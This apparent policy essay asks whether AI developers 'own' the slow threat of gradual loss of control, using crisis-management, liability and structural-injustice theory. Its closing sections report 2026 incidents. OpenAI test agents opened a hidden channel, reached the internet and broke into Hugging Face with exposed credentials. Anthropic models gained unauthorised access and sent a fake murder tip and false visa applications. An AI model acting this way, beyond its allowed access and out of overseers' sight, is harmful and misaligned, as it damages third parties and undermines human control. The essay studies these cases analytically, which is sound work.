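# Do AI developers give gradual loss of control an owner that other slow cross-border threats lack?

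## Threats that no institution owns, and gradual loss of control to AI

An ownerless threat is a danger that no person or institution has both the duty and the power to deal with as a whole. Drug-resistant bacteria and shrinking aquifers are common examples. Such threats build up over decades and across borders, and the ministries, companies and international bodies involved each deal with only part of the problem. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) looks like an easier case because, unlike antibiotic resistance, it has identifiable developers. A fairly small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose models and decides how to release them, so a court or regulator knows which companies to contact.

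Some researchers, however, worry about gradual loss of control, which is a slow, hard-to-reverse decline in people's ability to steer AI systems, or the institutions that depend on those systems, without any single takeover event. Stopping drug resistance is no one's job, but preventing gradual loss of control may be different because the developers, the organisations that train the models, are publicly known. Whether they are responsible for preventing it depends on what kind of failure it would be and who else would contribute to it.

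### Crises without a clear owner

In *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management*, the political scientist Arjen Boin (2009) describes a transboundary crisis as one in which several life-sustaining systems or infrastructures are acutely threatened and the causes of the failure, or the ways to fix it, remain unclear. Such a crisis crosses national borders and has no clear beginning or end. It also spreads from one function to another, as the credit crunch of 2008 spread from banks to American car makers. One of his examples is SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China to at least 37 countries. It is known to have killed fewer than a thousand people, yet it hurt the travel industry and forced the Chinese authorities to rebuild their crisis management.

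When a crisis spreads over many places and functions, Boin writes, it is "not clear who 'owns' the crisis and who must deal with it", and a power vacuum can follow. The problems rarely fall within one agency's domain, so a crisis typically has several owners "or no owners at all". His account of Hurricane Gustav, which blacked out Baton Rouge, the capital of Louisiana, for nearly two weeks in 2008, illustrates the problem. The city government was responsible for dealing with dark hospitals and empty supermarkets, but every remedy depended on electricity that only Entergy, a private utility, could restore.

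Boin's definition asks for an acute threat, which drug resistance is not for most of its life. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, proposed the term creeping crisis for the slow kind. Their definition has four elements, which the same authors set out one by one in a later book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021):

- a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems builds up over time and space;
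- smaller precursor events foreshadow it, as forest fires do in a warming climate;
- political and public attention to it rises and falls;
- authorities respond only in part, or too little.

A creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and it can alarm a whole society once people recognise it. Poverty and congested roads are not creeping crises because they are chronic problems that everyone already recognises.

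Boin and colleagues offer several reasons, many from research on political agendas, why authorities respond so weakly to threats even when they have years to act. The public, the press and politicians can attend to only a few problems at once and soon tire of each. Handling a precursor event well can make matters worse, because attention fades once the visible symptom is gone. Societies also often depend on what produces the threat (examples include cheap antibiotics, big data and carbon-emitting vehicles) and would rather live with the danger than give it up. Politicians who call something a crisis become responsible for it and can expect blame if it goes badly, so a minister who thinks the disaster will arrive after he has left office does better to say nothing.

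The reason most relevant to ownership is organisational. Some government staff manage agreed risks, for instance through regulation, and others respond once disaster strikes. A creeping crisis is neither an agreed risk nor a full-blown emergency, so neither group is responsible for it. Boin and colleagues call its ownership "ill-defined" and think this makes an organised early response unlikely. They do not take the idea much further. Their article lists what determines the ownership of a creeping crisis as an open research question, and their book includes crisis ownership among the neglected aspects of the field, although its chapter on antimicrobial resistance, by Alina Engström, finds that a lack of ownership hampers the response.

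"Ownerless" is therefore a later label for what the crisis researchers described as threats with unclear, multiple or missing owners. A threat with several partial owners may need a different remedy from a threat with none. In Boin and colleagues' account, a government comes to own a crisis by acting on it, whereas the argument for treating AI developers as owners starts from the fact that they made the AI.

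### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how people could slowly lose control to AI. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought and so cannot neglect the people who supply them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been present. If AI can supply the labour and thought more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

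The US economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have made up around 60% of it for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. On this account, firms hand their decisions to AI because a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose to rivals that don't. Labour's share of income then falls, household spending power falls with it, and production shifts towards whatever the remaining buyers want.

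Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and growth figures don't show the change. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy is wealthy.

Culture has had a crude safeguard of the same sort. Ideas and practices need human hosts to spread, so a pattern that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful pattern can spread without healthy hosts. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines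 of prompting could produce similar behaviour in a different company's model, Llama 3.1 405B. The harm was slight, by the paper's own account, and the example is meant to show that a cultural pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gave even autocratic governments a reason to invest in schools, and it means soldiers and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens, as evidence of what happens when the need lessens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would be in much the same position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer need people to agree to carry out its orders, a check that even oil states still face.

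The three systems can correct one another, as when states regulate markets or culture shapes governments, but the paper argues that influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to bend both policy and public attitudes. Solving a problem in one system can also shift it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households keep their purchasing power, but they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. The state gains leverage over them just as its own reasons to heed them are fading. The incentive to replace people also acts on all three systems at once. It takes effect without scheming by any AI, because companies, officials and individuals only have to follow their local incentives.

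Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, describes a common response to this argument as a shell game. Specialists in one of the systems tend to assume that another will deal with the problem: the state will regulate the economy, or culture will restrain the state. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible for the problem, which is close to Boin's crisis with several owners or none.

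Earlier works had made similar arguments. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes institutions ever better at meeting goals they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, until human intentions no longer steer society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguished the familiar "decisive" catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse.

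This argument rests on incentives, with historical analogies in support, and Kulveit and colleagues list ways of measuring the drift as future work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win on efficiency even when their output departs from human values, important work will drift from those values while people are still nominally doing it. This is also a conjecture, but researchers could check it much sooner.

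Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies quarrel over new technologies and organise against them, and the expectation of a great change can cause upheaval before the change arrives. The objection seems right if the scenarios are read as forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic pressure would spread into the politics and culture through which people coordinate, but this would make resistance harder without ruling it out. The objection settles less about ownership, because a creeping crisis can stall or reverse, as Boin and colleagues allow, without any institution having been responsible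 for stopping it.

### Three cases that writers often run together

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions from across the field and found no agreement firm enough for policymakers to use, and a practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena. Identifying who is responsible for it requires first asking what goes wrong, and the answers differ widely.

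One possibility is escape, in which a single AI system acts against its overseers, or around them, and they cannot regain control of it. Researchers also call this active loss of control, and the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 fall into this category. It is the case that best fits the International AI Safety Report's phrase, quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, about systems that "operate outside of anyone's control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on a power-seeking version, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Even when other facts about an escape are disputed, it involves a particular system that somebody trained.

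Kasirzadeh describes how harms from AI could accumulate. Many systems fail or are misused in limited ways. One leaks personal data, another floods an election with false stories, and others help criminals break into networks. Society could survive any of these alone, but the danger is that together they weaken its resilience before a shock arrives. A person harmed by the leak may be able to hold somebody to account for it, but it is much harder to say who is responsible for the weakened society. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

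In the third case, displacement, people can lose influence even when every system does what its operator asked and every purchase makes commercial sense. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can continue while each AI system meets the local specification of its goals, and they conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. Displacement largely overlaps with passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of strong trust. It also does not require superhuman machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can lose degrees of control to AI far below that level, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

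Writers easily merge accumulation and displacement because both are slow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, as smaller disruptions that build up until a critical event. It then models the risk with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over human labour and people lose their autonomy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also groups both accounts under the speed at which control is lost.

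Speed is a poor guide to responsibility. An investigator can find something wrong with each product after an accumulation of faults, but after displacement will find working products and satisfied customers, with remedies that lie well outside the laboratory. *Dimensional Characterization* places much of the risk management "downstream", in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Severity does not help either, because any of the three cases could in principle end in the top band of the scale used by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its three bands range from harm too small to have national consequences to permanent and maximally severe loss.

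Displacement also fits the definition of a creeping crisis less well than drug resistance does. Precursor events are supposed to reveal a creeping crisis, and accumulation would produce many of them. But the early signs of displacement may look like success, such as higher output, cheaper services and quicker decisions. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

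### Who stands between a model and its effects

Several parties usually handle an AI model before it affects anyone. The developer trains a general-purpose model, using chips, cloud computing and data that come mostly from other companies. An application builder turns the model into a product, such as a tool that sorts job applications. An operator, which may be a firm, a public agency or a single person, runs the product, and a user gives it tasks and acts on the results. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it runs a chatbot on its own models. Under the European Union's AI Act, whose terms *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies to 1,901 AI incidents, a "provider" markets a system or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses one under its authority. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for whoever adapts the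 model for a specific use, which is closer to an application builder. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces relationships among about 9,700 organisations through more than 13,000 public documents. It starts from 36 large model providers and covers them most densely, so it probably misses most of the ordinary businesses that use AI products. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that spreading the work over so many organisations blurs their responsibilities and makes liability hard to assign. Where they communicate poorly, a flaw in one model update can spread to many products downstream. Users know best what they want the system for but may know nothing of weaknesses introduced earlier, and according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, no single entity controls the whole chain.

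## What it means to own a threat

Saying that AI developers own the threat of gradual loss of control could mean that they caused it, that they deserve blame for it, that they should pay for it, or that they have the job and the means to deal with it. In an ordinary accident, one party often fits all four descriptions. A driver who backs into a parked car caused the dent, is to blame for it, has to pay for it, and can have it repaired. One party rarely fits all four when a threat is slow and has many contributors, so each meaning needs its own test.

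| The owner is the party that... | Test question |
|---|---|
| caused the threat | Did its conduct help to bring the threat about? |
| deserves blame | Could it have foreseen the harm and acted otherwise, and did it fall short of what others could fairly expect? |
| must pay | Does a law or an agreement oblige it to pay for the harm? |
| is in charge | Does it have both the duty to deal with the threat and the power to do so? |

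Only the test of whether anyone is in charge matches the definition of an ownerless threat. A threat can be ownerless even if it has a known cause, an obvious culprit and a wealthy defendant.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, draw a similar division from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They separate causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. Role-responsibility comes closest to being in charge, but a person can hold a duty without the power to carry it out. They would call that a badly assigned role. They think a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Their example of a duty nobody could fulfil is expecting the person in a self-driving car to take over instantly.

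### Causing a harm, deserving blame and paying

The obvious test for a cause, whether the harm would have happened without it, fails when there are more contributors than the harm requires. Suppose seven factories each pour one barrel of solvent into a lake, and five barrels are enough to kill the fish. If any one factory had held back, the other six barrels would still have killed the fish, so by this test no factory caused their death. Porter and colleagues suggest a better rule, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Five barrels are enough to kill the fish and four are not, so each factory is necessary to any set of five that includes it. All seven factories are therefore causes.

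The rule matters for AI because a developer can often say, truthfully, that if it had held back its model, a competitor would have released a similar one. This does not show that the developer played no part in the result. But a party can pass the NESS test without being the most important cause, so operators, customers, chip makers and investors may all pass it too, and the test cannot pick out an owner by itself.

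Porter and colleagues argue that a party deserves blame only if it caused the outcome voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect. In practice, people often blame whoever stood closest to the harm. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures. Only the driver carried criminal liability, and prosecutors did not charge the Uber division that ran the tests. Researchers call someone in the driver's position a moral crumple zone, because she absorbs the blame for a larger system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The opposite problem, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame, is called a responsibility gap.

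Who pays for a harm depends on legal rules as well as on conduct. To win a negligence case, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered harm of that kind. Strict liability removes the need to show a lack of care, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. An insurer may pay for a loss it did nothing to cause. The payer and the culprit can therefore be different people. The prospect of a large bill may make a company careful in advance, but liability arises only after a harm occurs, which is a serious drawback when the harm is hard to reverse.

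### Taking charge of a problem

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield used "ownership" in yet another way in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), which examined how drink-driving in the United States came to look like a failing of individual drivers. Gardella (2009) explains the book's three main terms in *Boire ou conduire*, a review of the French translation. The owners of a public problem are the groups that can create or steer its public definition. Causal responsibility belongs to whoever the public sees as the cause. Political responsibility belongs to the public institutions whose job is to solve the problem.

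Gusfield thought that these three depend on one another. From the 1920s, the National Safety Council and the wider traffic safety movement promoted the view that accidents come mainly from how people drive. Researchers then concentrated on alcohol and paid little attention to drivers' age and experience or the type of road, while legislators treated drunk drivers as criminals. In the 1960s a rival movement, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, drew attention to the injuries and to car makers' reluctance to build stronger vehicles. It attributed the same crashes to a different cause and so called for a different policy. One could also trace a crash to the car starting for a drunk driver, and fit cars with a lock that requires a breath test.

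A group can own a problem in Gusfield's sense without having caused it or being able to solve it. The Communication Initiative, summarising research on the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Drivers, credits the group with making drink-driving a major social problem after the group appeared in 1981. The group had caused no crashes and could not arrest anyone.

The power to define a problem affects the answers to all four tests, though it is not one of them. If loss of control means that an AI system escapes its overseers, people would naturally look to the laboratory for both the cause and the remedy. If it means displacement, in which people lose influence even though every product works, they would look to employers, tax systems and governments. Developers who shaped the public definition would own the problem in Gusfield's sense, but they could define it much more narrowly than the threat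 and take responsibility only for that narrow version.

Risk managers use a stricter definition. The final draft of the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The owner must answer for the result and be allowed to make the necessary decisions, but need not have caused the risk. For example, a hospital can make its chief pharmacist the owner of the risk of drug shortages even if she has never caused one.

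This definition covers the duty and the power that an ownerless threat lacks, but ISO wrote it for risks that organisations face. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk always concerns somebody's objectives. An AI company could list lawsuits, stolen models and new regulation in its risk register, with a named owner for each, while nobody at the company owned the risk that people in general will lose influence. ISO also notes that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another. Displacement fits this, since the automation that weakens workers' bargaining power earns money for the company that sells it.

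Senior managers can appoint a risk owner within their own organisation. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, guidance for public bodies, makes one person or governing body ultimately responsible for having systems of risk management and for deciding how much risk to tolerate. A chief risk officer, if there is one, looks after the framework and advises. No one has equivalent authority over all the companies and countries involved in a cross-border threat. Even within a single government, slow threats fall between the responsibilities of risk managers and those of emergency staff. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, call for a new type of organisation with its own resources for watching such threats, partly because an apparent improvement can hide a longer-term decline. Such an organisation would still need the power to act on what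 it found.

### Three invented cases

A storage tank bursts at a chemical factory, and solvent runs into a river that crosses a border. The company caused the spill by skipping inspections, so it deserves blame, and a court orders it to pay. But the company cannot close a town's water supply or send a crew across the border without permission, and neither can any contractor it hires. If neither government has authority over the whole river, no one is in charge of the cleanup, even though it is clear who caused the spill, who is to blame and who must pay.

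When a new strain of influenza arrives from abroad, a health agency with a legal duty to contain epidemics has to respond, even though it did not cause the outbreak and owes the patients no compensation. Political scientists use a similar distinction when they study public opinion. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, for example, separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. If the agency wastes a month, it may deserve blame for the deaths its delay caused, so taking charge of a threat exposes an organisation to blame it could otherwise have avoided. If parliament gives the agency the duty but no money for vaccines, the agency has only part of what an owner needs.

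In the last case, a company sells roof sealant for twenty years. It has every permit and runs every test available at the time. Chemists then discover that rain slowly turns the sealant into a compound that kills bees. The company caused the harm but could not have foreseen it, so it does not deserve blame, and a negligence claim would probably fail. Under strict liability, the company might have to pay anyway. Either way, it cannot strip the sealant from two million roofs that belong to other people.

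The sealant company is the closest of the three to a developer whose models contribute to displacement, because its product worked as intended and satisfied its customers. But responsibility is harder to trace in the AI case, because a decline in people's influence leaves no evidence as clear as a compound that chemists can find in the soil and link to a manufacturer.

### Responsibility for harm that nobody directs

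Each of these cases has at most one company at its centre. Gradual loss of control may come from thousands of organisations doing ordinary business. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of responsibility for harms with this structure, and her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who relied on many subcontractors, and some of the sewing was done in workers' homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Small subcontractors often operate close to insolvency, which limits what they could change even if they wanted to.

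Young calls the result a structural injustice. Many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and their combined actions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while other people benefit. She contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility for it. The liability model assigns blame or a duty to compensate to whoever directly caused the harm, taking into account whether they acted voluntarily and knew what would follow. Under the social connection model, contributing to the process is enough to bear some responsibility, so people who buy the clothes share it even though they neither directed the process nor intended its outcome.

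Beck (2020) describes the other differences in *Two forms of responsibility*. Someone using the liability model takes normal conditions as given and looks for departures from them, whereas someone using the social connection model questions the conditions themselves. The social connection model is also mainly about changing the process in future. People share the responsibility and can discharge it only by acting together. Young wanted to keep liability, which she thought appropriate for a factory manager who directly harms workers.

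In terms of the four tests, the liability model uses cause to establish blame, and blame to establish who must pay. Under Young's alternative, anyone who contributes to a harm has a duty to help stop it, whether or not they are to blame. This fits displacement better, because an investigator might find no culprit. Young's model applies most clearly to the version that Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities. It is less clear that people who grow richer while making fewer decisions suffer an injustice in Young's sense, though they might if somebody else could dominate them.

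The main objection is that a responsibility shared by everyone may bind nobody. If a shopper, a retailer and a government are all responsible for sweatshops, each can wait for the others, and the theory does not specify what any of them must do. Beck discusses a similar remark, "Where all are guilty, nobody is", which the philosopher Hannah Arendt made about Germany after the Second World War. She thought that talk of collective guilt there protected the people who had actually done wrong.

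Young replies that people can share a responsibility without sharing it equally. How much a party should do depends on its power over the process, its privileges, its interest in change and its ability to act with others. Arendt's remark does not apply directly to Young's theory, which separates responsibility from guilt. But Young concedes that her criteria are imprecise, and Beck adds that they can conflict. The parties with the most power often have the least interest in change, as with countries that export fossil fuels. AI developers could be in the same position, since they have more influence than most over how quickly AI replaces people and earn money when it does.

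Beck also rejects the sharp separation of responsibility from guilt. He argues that Arendt did not consistently separate them, and that on her view a person who refuses a political responsibility without a good excuse may be blameworthy. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) likewise objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. These criticisms seem right, and accepting them makes Young's theory more useful here. A developer that did nothing wrong in releasing a model could still deserve blame later if it saw what was happening and refused to help.

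Young's account of political institutions gives a better answer to the worry that nobody is bound. She regards institutions as means by which people fulfil obligations they already have. People who share responsibility for a threat could therefore fulfil that responsibility by creating a body with a specific duty and enough power, as a government tries to do when it puts a public body in charge of AI risk. Their shared responsibility is a reason to appoint an owner, but until they do, the threat has none, even if every contributor has a moral duty to act.

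### How far a known maker gets the argument

Knowing who built a model answers at most the question about cause, and may not answer it fully. A company's records can show that it trained a particular model, but whether the model helped cause a threat depends on what operators did with it and on which threat is at issue. The link is fairly direct if the model escapes its overseers, but much weaker if thousands of firms use the model to replace staff and together, years later, these changes make governments depend less on their citizens.

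Each of the other meanings needs further premises. A developer deserves blame only if it could have foreseen the decline, had a real alternative and fell short of a reasonable standard. It has to pay only if somebody suffered a loss that courts recognise and a legal rule connects that loss to the developer. Even then, victims will collect only if the developer has the money. A developer is in charge only if it has a duty to deal with the whole threat and has power over other developers' models and operators' decisions. This last condition is especially hard to meet because one company ordinarily has no authority over its competitors or over how its customers organise their work. A developer with a duty to slow its customers' reliance on AI would also have a conflict of interest, which Porter and colleagues say a well-assigned role should avoid.

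A threat also does not need a maker to have an owner. The health agency in the invented case owns an epidemic that nobody made. Governments could in principle give drug resistance an owner by creating a body with a sufficient mandate and budget, so having a maker does not by itself set AI apart from other slow threats. A known maker is still useful, because it understands the product and can change it before release.

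Concentrating on the maker also carries a risk. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* observes that moral responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among the parties. If two assassins independently shoot a mayor and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. Yet people tend to reduce one party's responsibility once they have identified another. Blaming AI developers could therefore lead the public to expect less of operators and governments, including those with powers that developers lack. Fewer people might then work to prevent the threat, even though it had a more obvious culprit.

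### Degrees of ownership

Ownership is usually partial. We can define "less ownerless" by dividing a threat into parts according to its causes, the places it affects and the stages at which somebody could act, such as monitoring, prevention and repair. The effects of one part on another also count as parts, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another, as in Kulveit and colleagues' example of a state that protects household incomes but no longer depends on its citizens' work. A part has an owner if some party has both the duty and the power to deal with it, and the ownership gap is the set of parts without an owner. A threat becomes less ownerless when at least one part gains an owner and no part loses one.

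Suppose nobody has authority over the polluted river at first. The upstream country then sets up an agency that must clean the country's stretch and has the equipment to do so. The spill now has a partial owner, but nobody owns the downstream stretch or the flow of solvent across the border. A joint commission with powers in both countries could own those too.

Duty and power also vary in strength. An organization may make a voluntary promise, have a legal duty to report problems, or face penalties if it does not prevent them. It may only be able to monitor a threat, or it may be able to issue warnings or order others to stop causing it. Ownership is only as strong as the weaker of the two. An agency that has a strict duty to stop an epidemic but can only publish advice is, in practice, responsible for little more than that advice. A company that could withdraw a dangerous product may keep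 selling it if it has no duty to withdraw it.

This rule can compare two arrangements for the same threat, such as AI with and without a new law on developers, though it does not always give an answer, because a law might create an owner for one part and remove the owner of another. Comparing different threats is harder, since their parts do not match and some matter far more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that faulty models account for a tenth of the expected harm from gradual loss of control and that ordinary decisions to use working models account for the rest. Making developers fully responsible for faults, with the power to correct them, would then cover only a tenth of that harm, however thorough their testing. To show that AI is less ownerless than drug resistance, one would have to establish which parts of the threat developers have both the duty and the power to deal with,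 and how much of the expected harm comes from those parts.

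## The argument that AI has identifiable builders

Some American officials argue that whoever makes an AI model should answer for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would do more for safety than making the creators of AI "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules, while Senator Josh Hawley wants new rules but would also hold makers responsible. Hawley told a hearing that month that if a recklessly made AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one) shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

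Bessent and Hawley had sudden harms in mind. Extended to gradual loss of control, the argument would run as follows:

1. Few organisations build the most capable general-purpose models.
2. The public knows which organisations they are.
3. These developers choose how to design their models, and when and how to release them.
4. They know more than anyone else about the risks, and they can change the product.
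5. Society can therefore hold them responsible for gradual loss of control.

The first four statements are about a product, whereas the fifth is about a trend in economies and governments. The conclusion needs a further premise, that whoever controls the product is also responsible for what its spread does to society. When a kettle scalds its owner, this premise can go unstated because the fault directly causes the injury. In displacement, people lose influence even though every system works, so the argument depends mostly on the missing premise.

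### How few developers there are

In September 2026, the White House reached an accord on voluntary safety commitments with six "frontier" developers, meaning companies whose models are among the most capable (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That count covers only American companies that reached an agreement with the government, so it leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. To map the whole supply chain, Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers. Depending on where one draws the line, there are between half a dozen and a few dozen developers, far fewer than the farms and clinics that use antibiotics.

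Few organisations can afford to develop AI at the largest scale. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital equipment in 2025 and Meta spent about $72 billion, much of it on data centres for AI. Early in 2026, Alphabet forecast spending of $175–185 billion for the year and Meta forecast $115–135 billion.

Use is concentrated as well. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the order of the three should be treated with some caution, and any measure of spending will undercount models that firms download and run cheaply themselves. But even a large error would leave a handful of companies supplying most of the market.

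So the first premise holds for the frontier at any given moment, but it is less secure over the decades that gradual loss of control might take. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Meta announced in October 2026 that its new model, Muse Wonder, had reached the frontier. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking abilities of its own before long. Displacement also doesn't require the best model. An insurer that wants to automate its claims department needs only a cheap model that is good enough, and far more organisations can supply one than can train a frontier model.

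A person can know who makes AI models without knowing whose model did a particular thing, so the second premise is less certain than the fame of the leading developers makes it seem. In 2026 several developers discovered this problem with their own models.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online hub where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), goes back to May, when an agent in a training run found it lacked a file. The agent had no authorised way to contact other agents, so it left a note asking for the file on an internal server that stores software packages. Other agents found the note, and agents began using the server to exchange messages. By 26 May they had also worked out how to make the server fetch pages from the internet.

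An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it collapsed. The managers who dealt with the collapse did not know the significance of what the team had seen. The security team rebuilt the server, accidentally wiping the message board, and let cybersecurity tests resume.

One of these tests, ExploitGym, asks agents to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. By 8 July agents stuck on such tasks had rebuilt the board, and they began to look for answers on other companies' computers. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed publicly online. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Washington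 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the AI research institute METR later counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had reached it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know which model they ran on (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It had also contacted the FBI before anyone traced the agents to OpenAI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on the package server. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging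 Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that the attackers were its own agents, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents reach the internet. Hugging Face cut off the stolen credentials, while OpenAI quarantined the model chiefly responsible, delayed training runs and isolated its tests more strictly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the week in which OpenAI worked out that its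 own agents were to blame.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test transcripts. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's testing environment, so even in these tests the developer did not control every part of the system. Anthropic also attributed the incidents partly to the models' behaviour. In a separate assessment, it found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

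### False visa applications and a false murder tip

Another set of incidents at Anthropic did much less damage and took much longer to surface. In one test, a model interacted with randomly chosen websites. On 18 July it reached a public site for tips to the Philadelphia police about unsolved killings, and it submitted an invented tip while posing as someone who might know about the case. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

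Anthropic's testing also produced 20 applications for American visas, one in May and 19 in August, all submitted through the State Department's public web form. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the department processed none of them and that nobody had breached its systems. Kahn adds that the agent had left some required fields blank. Other agents tried to use property maps and government services without permission or payment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

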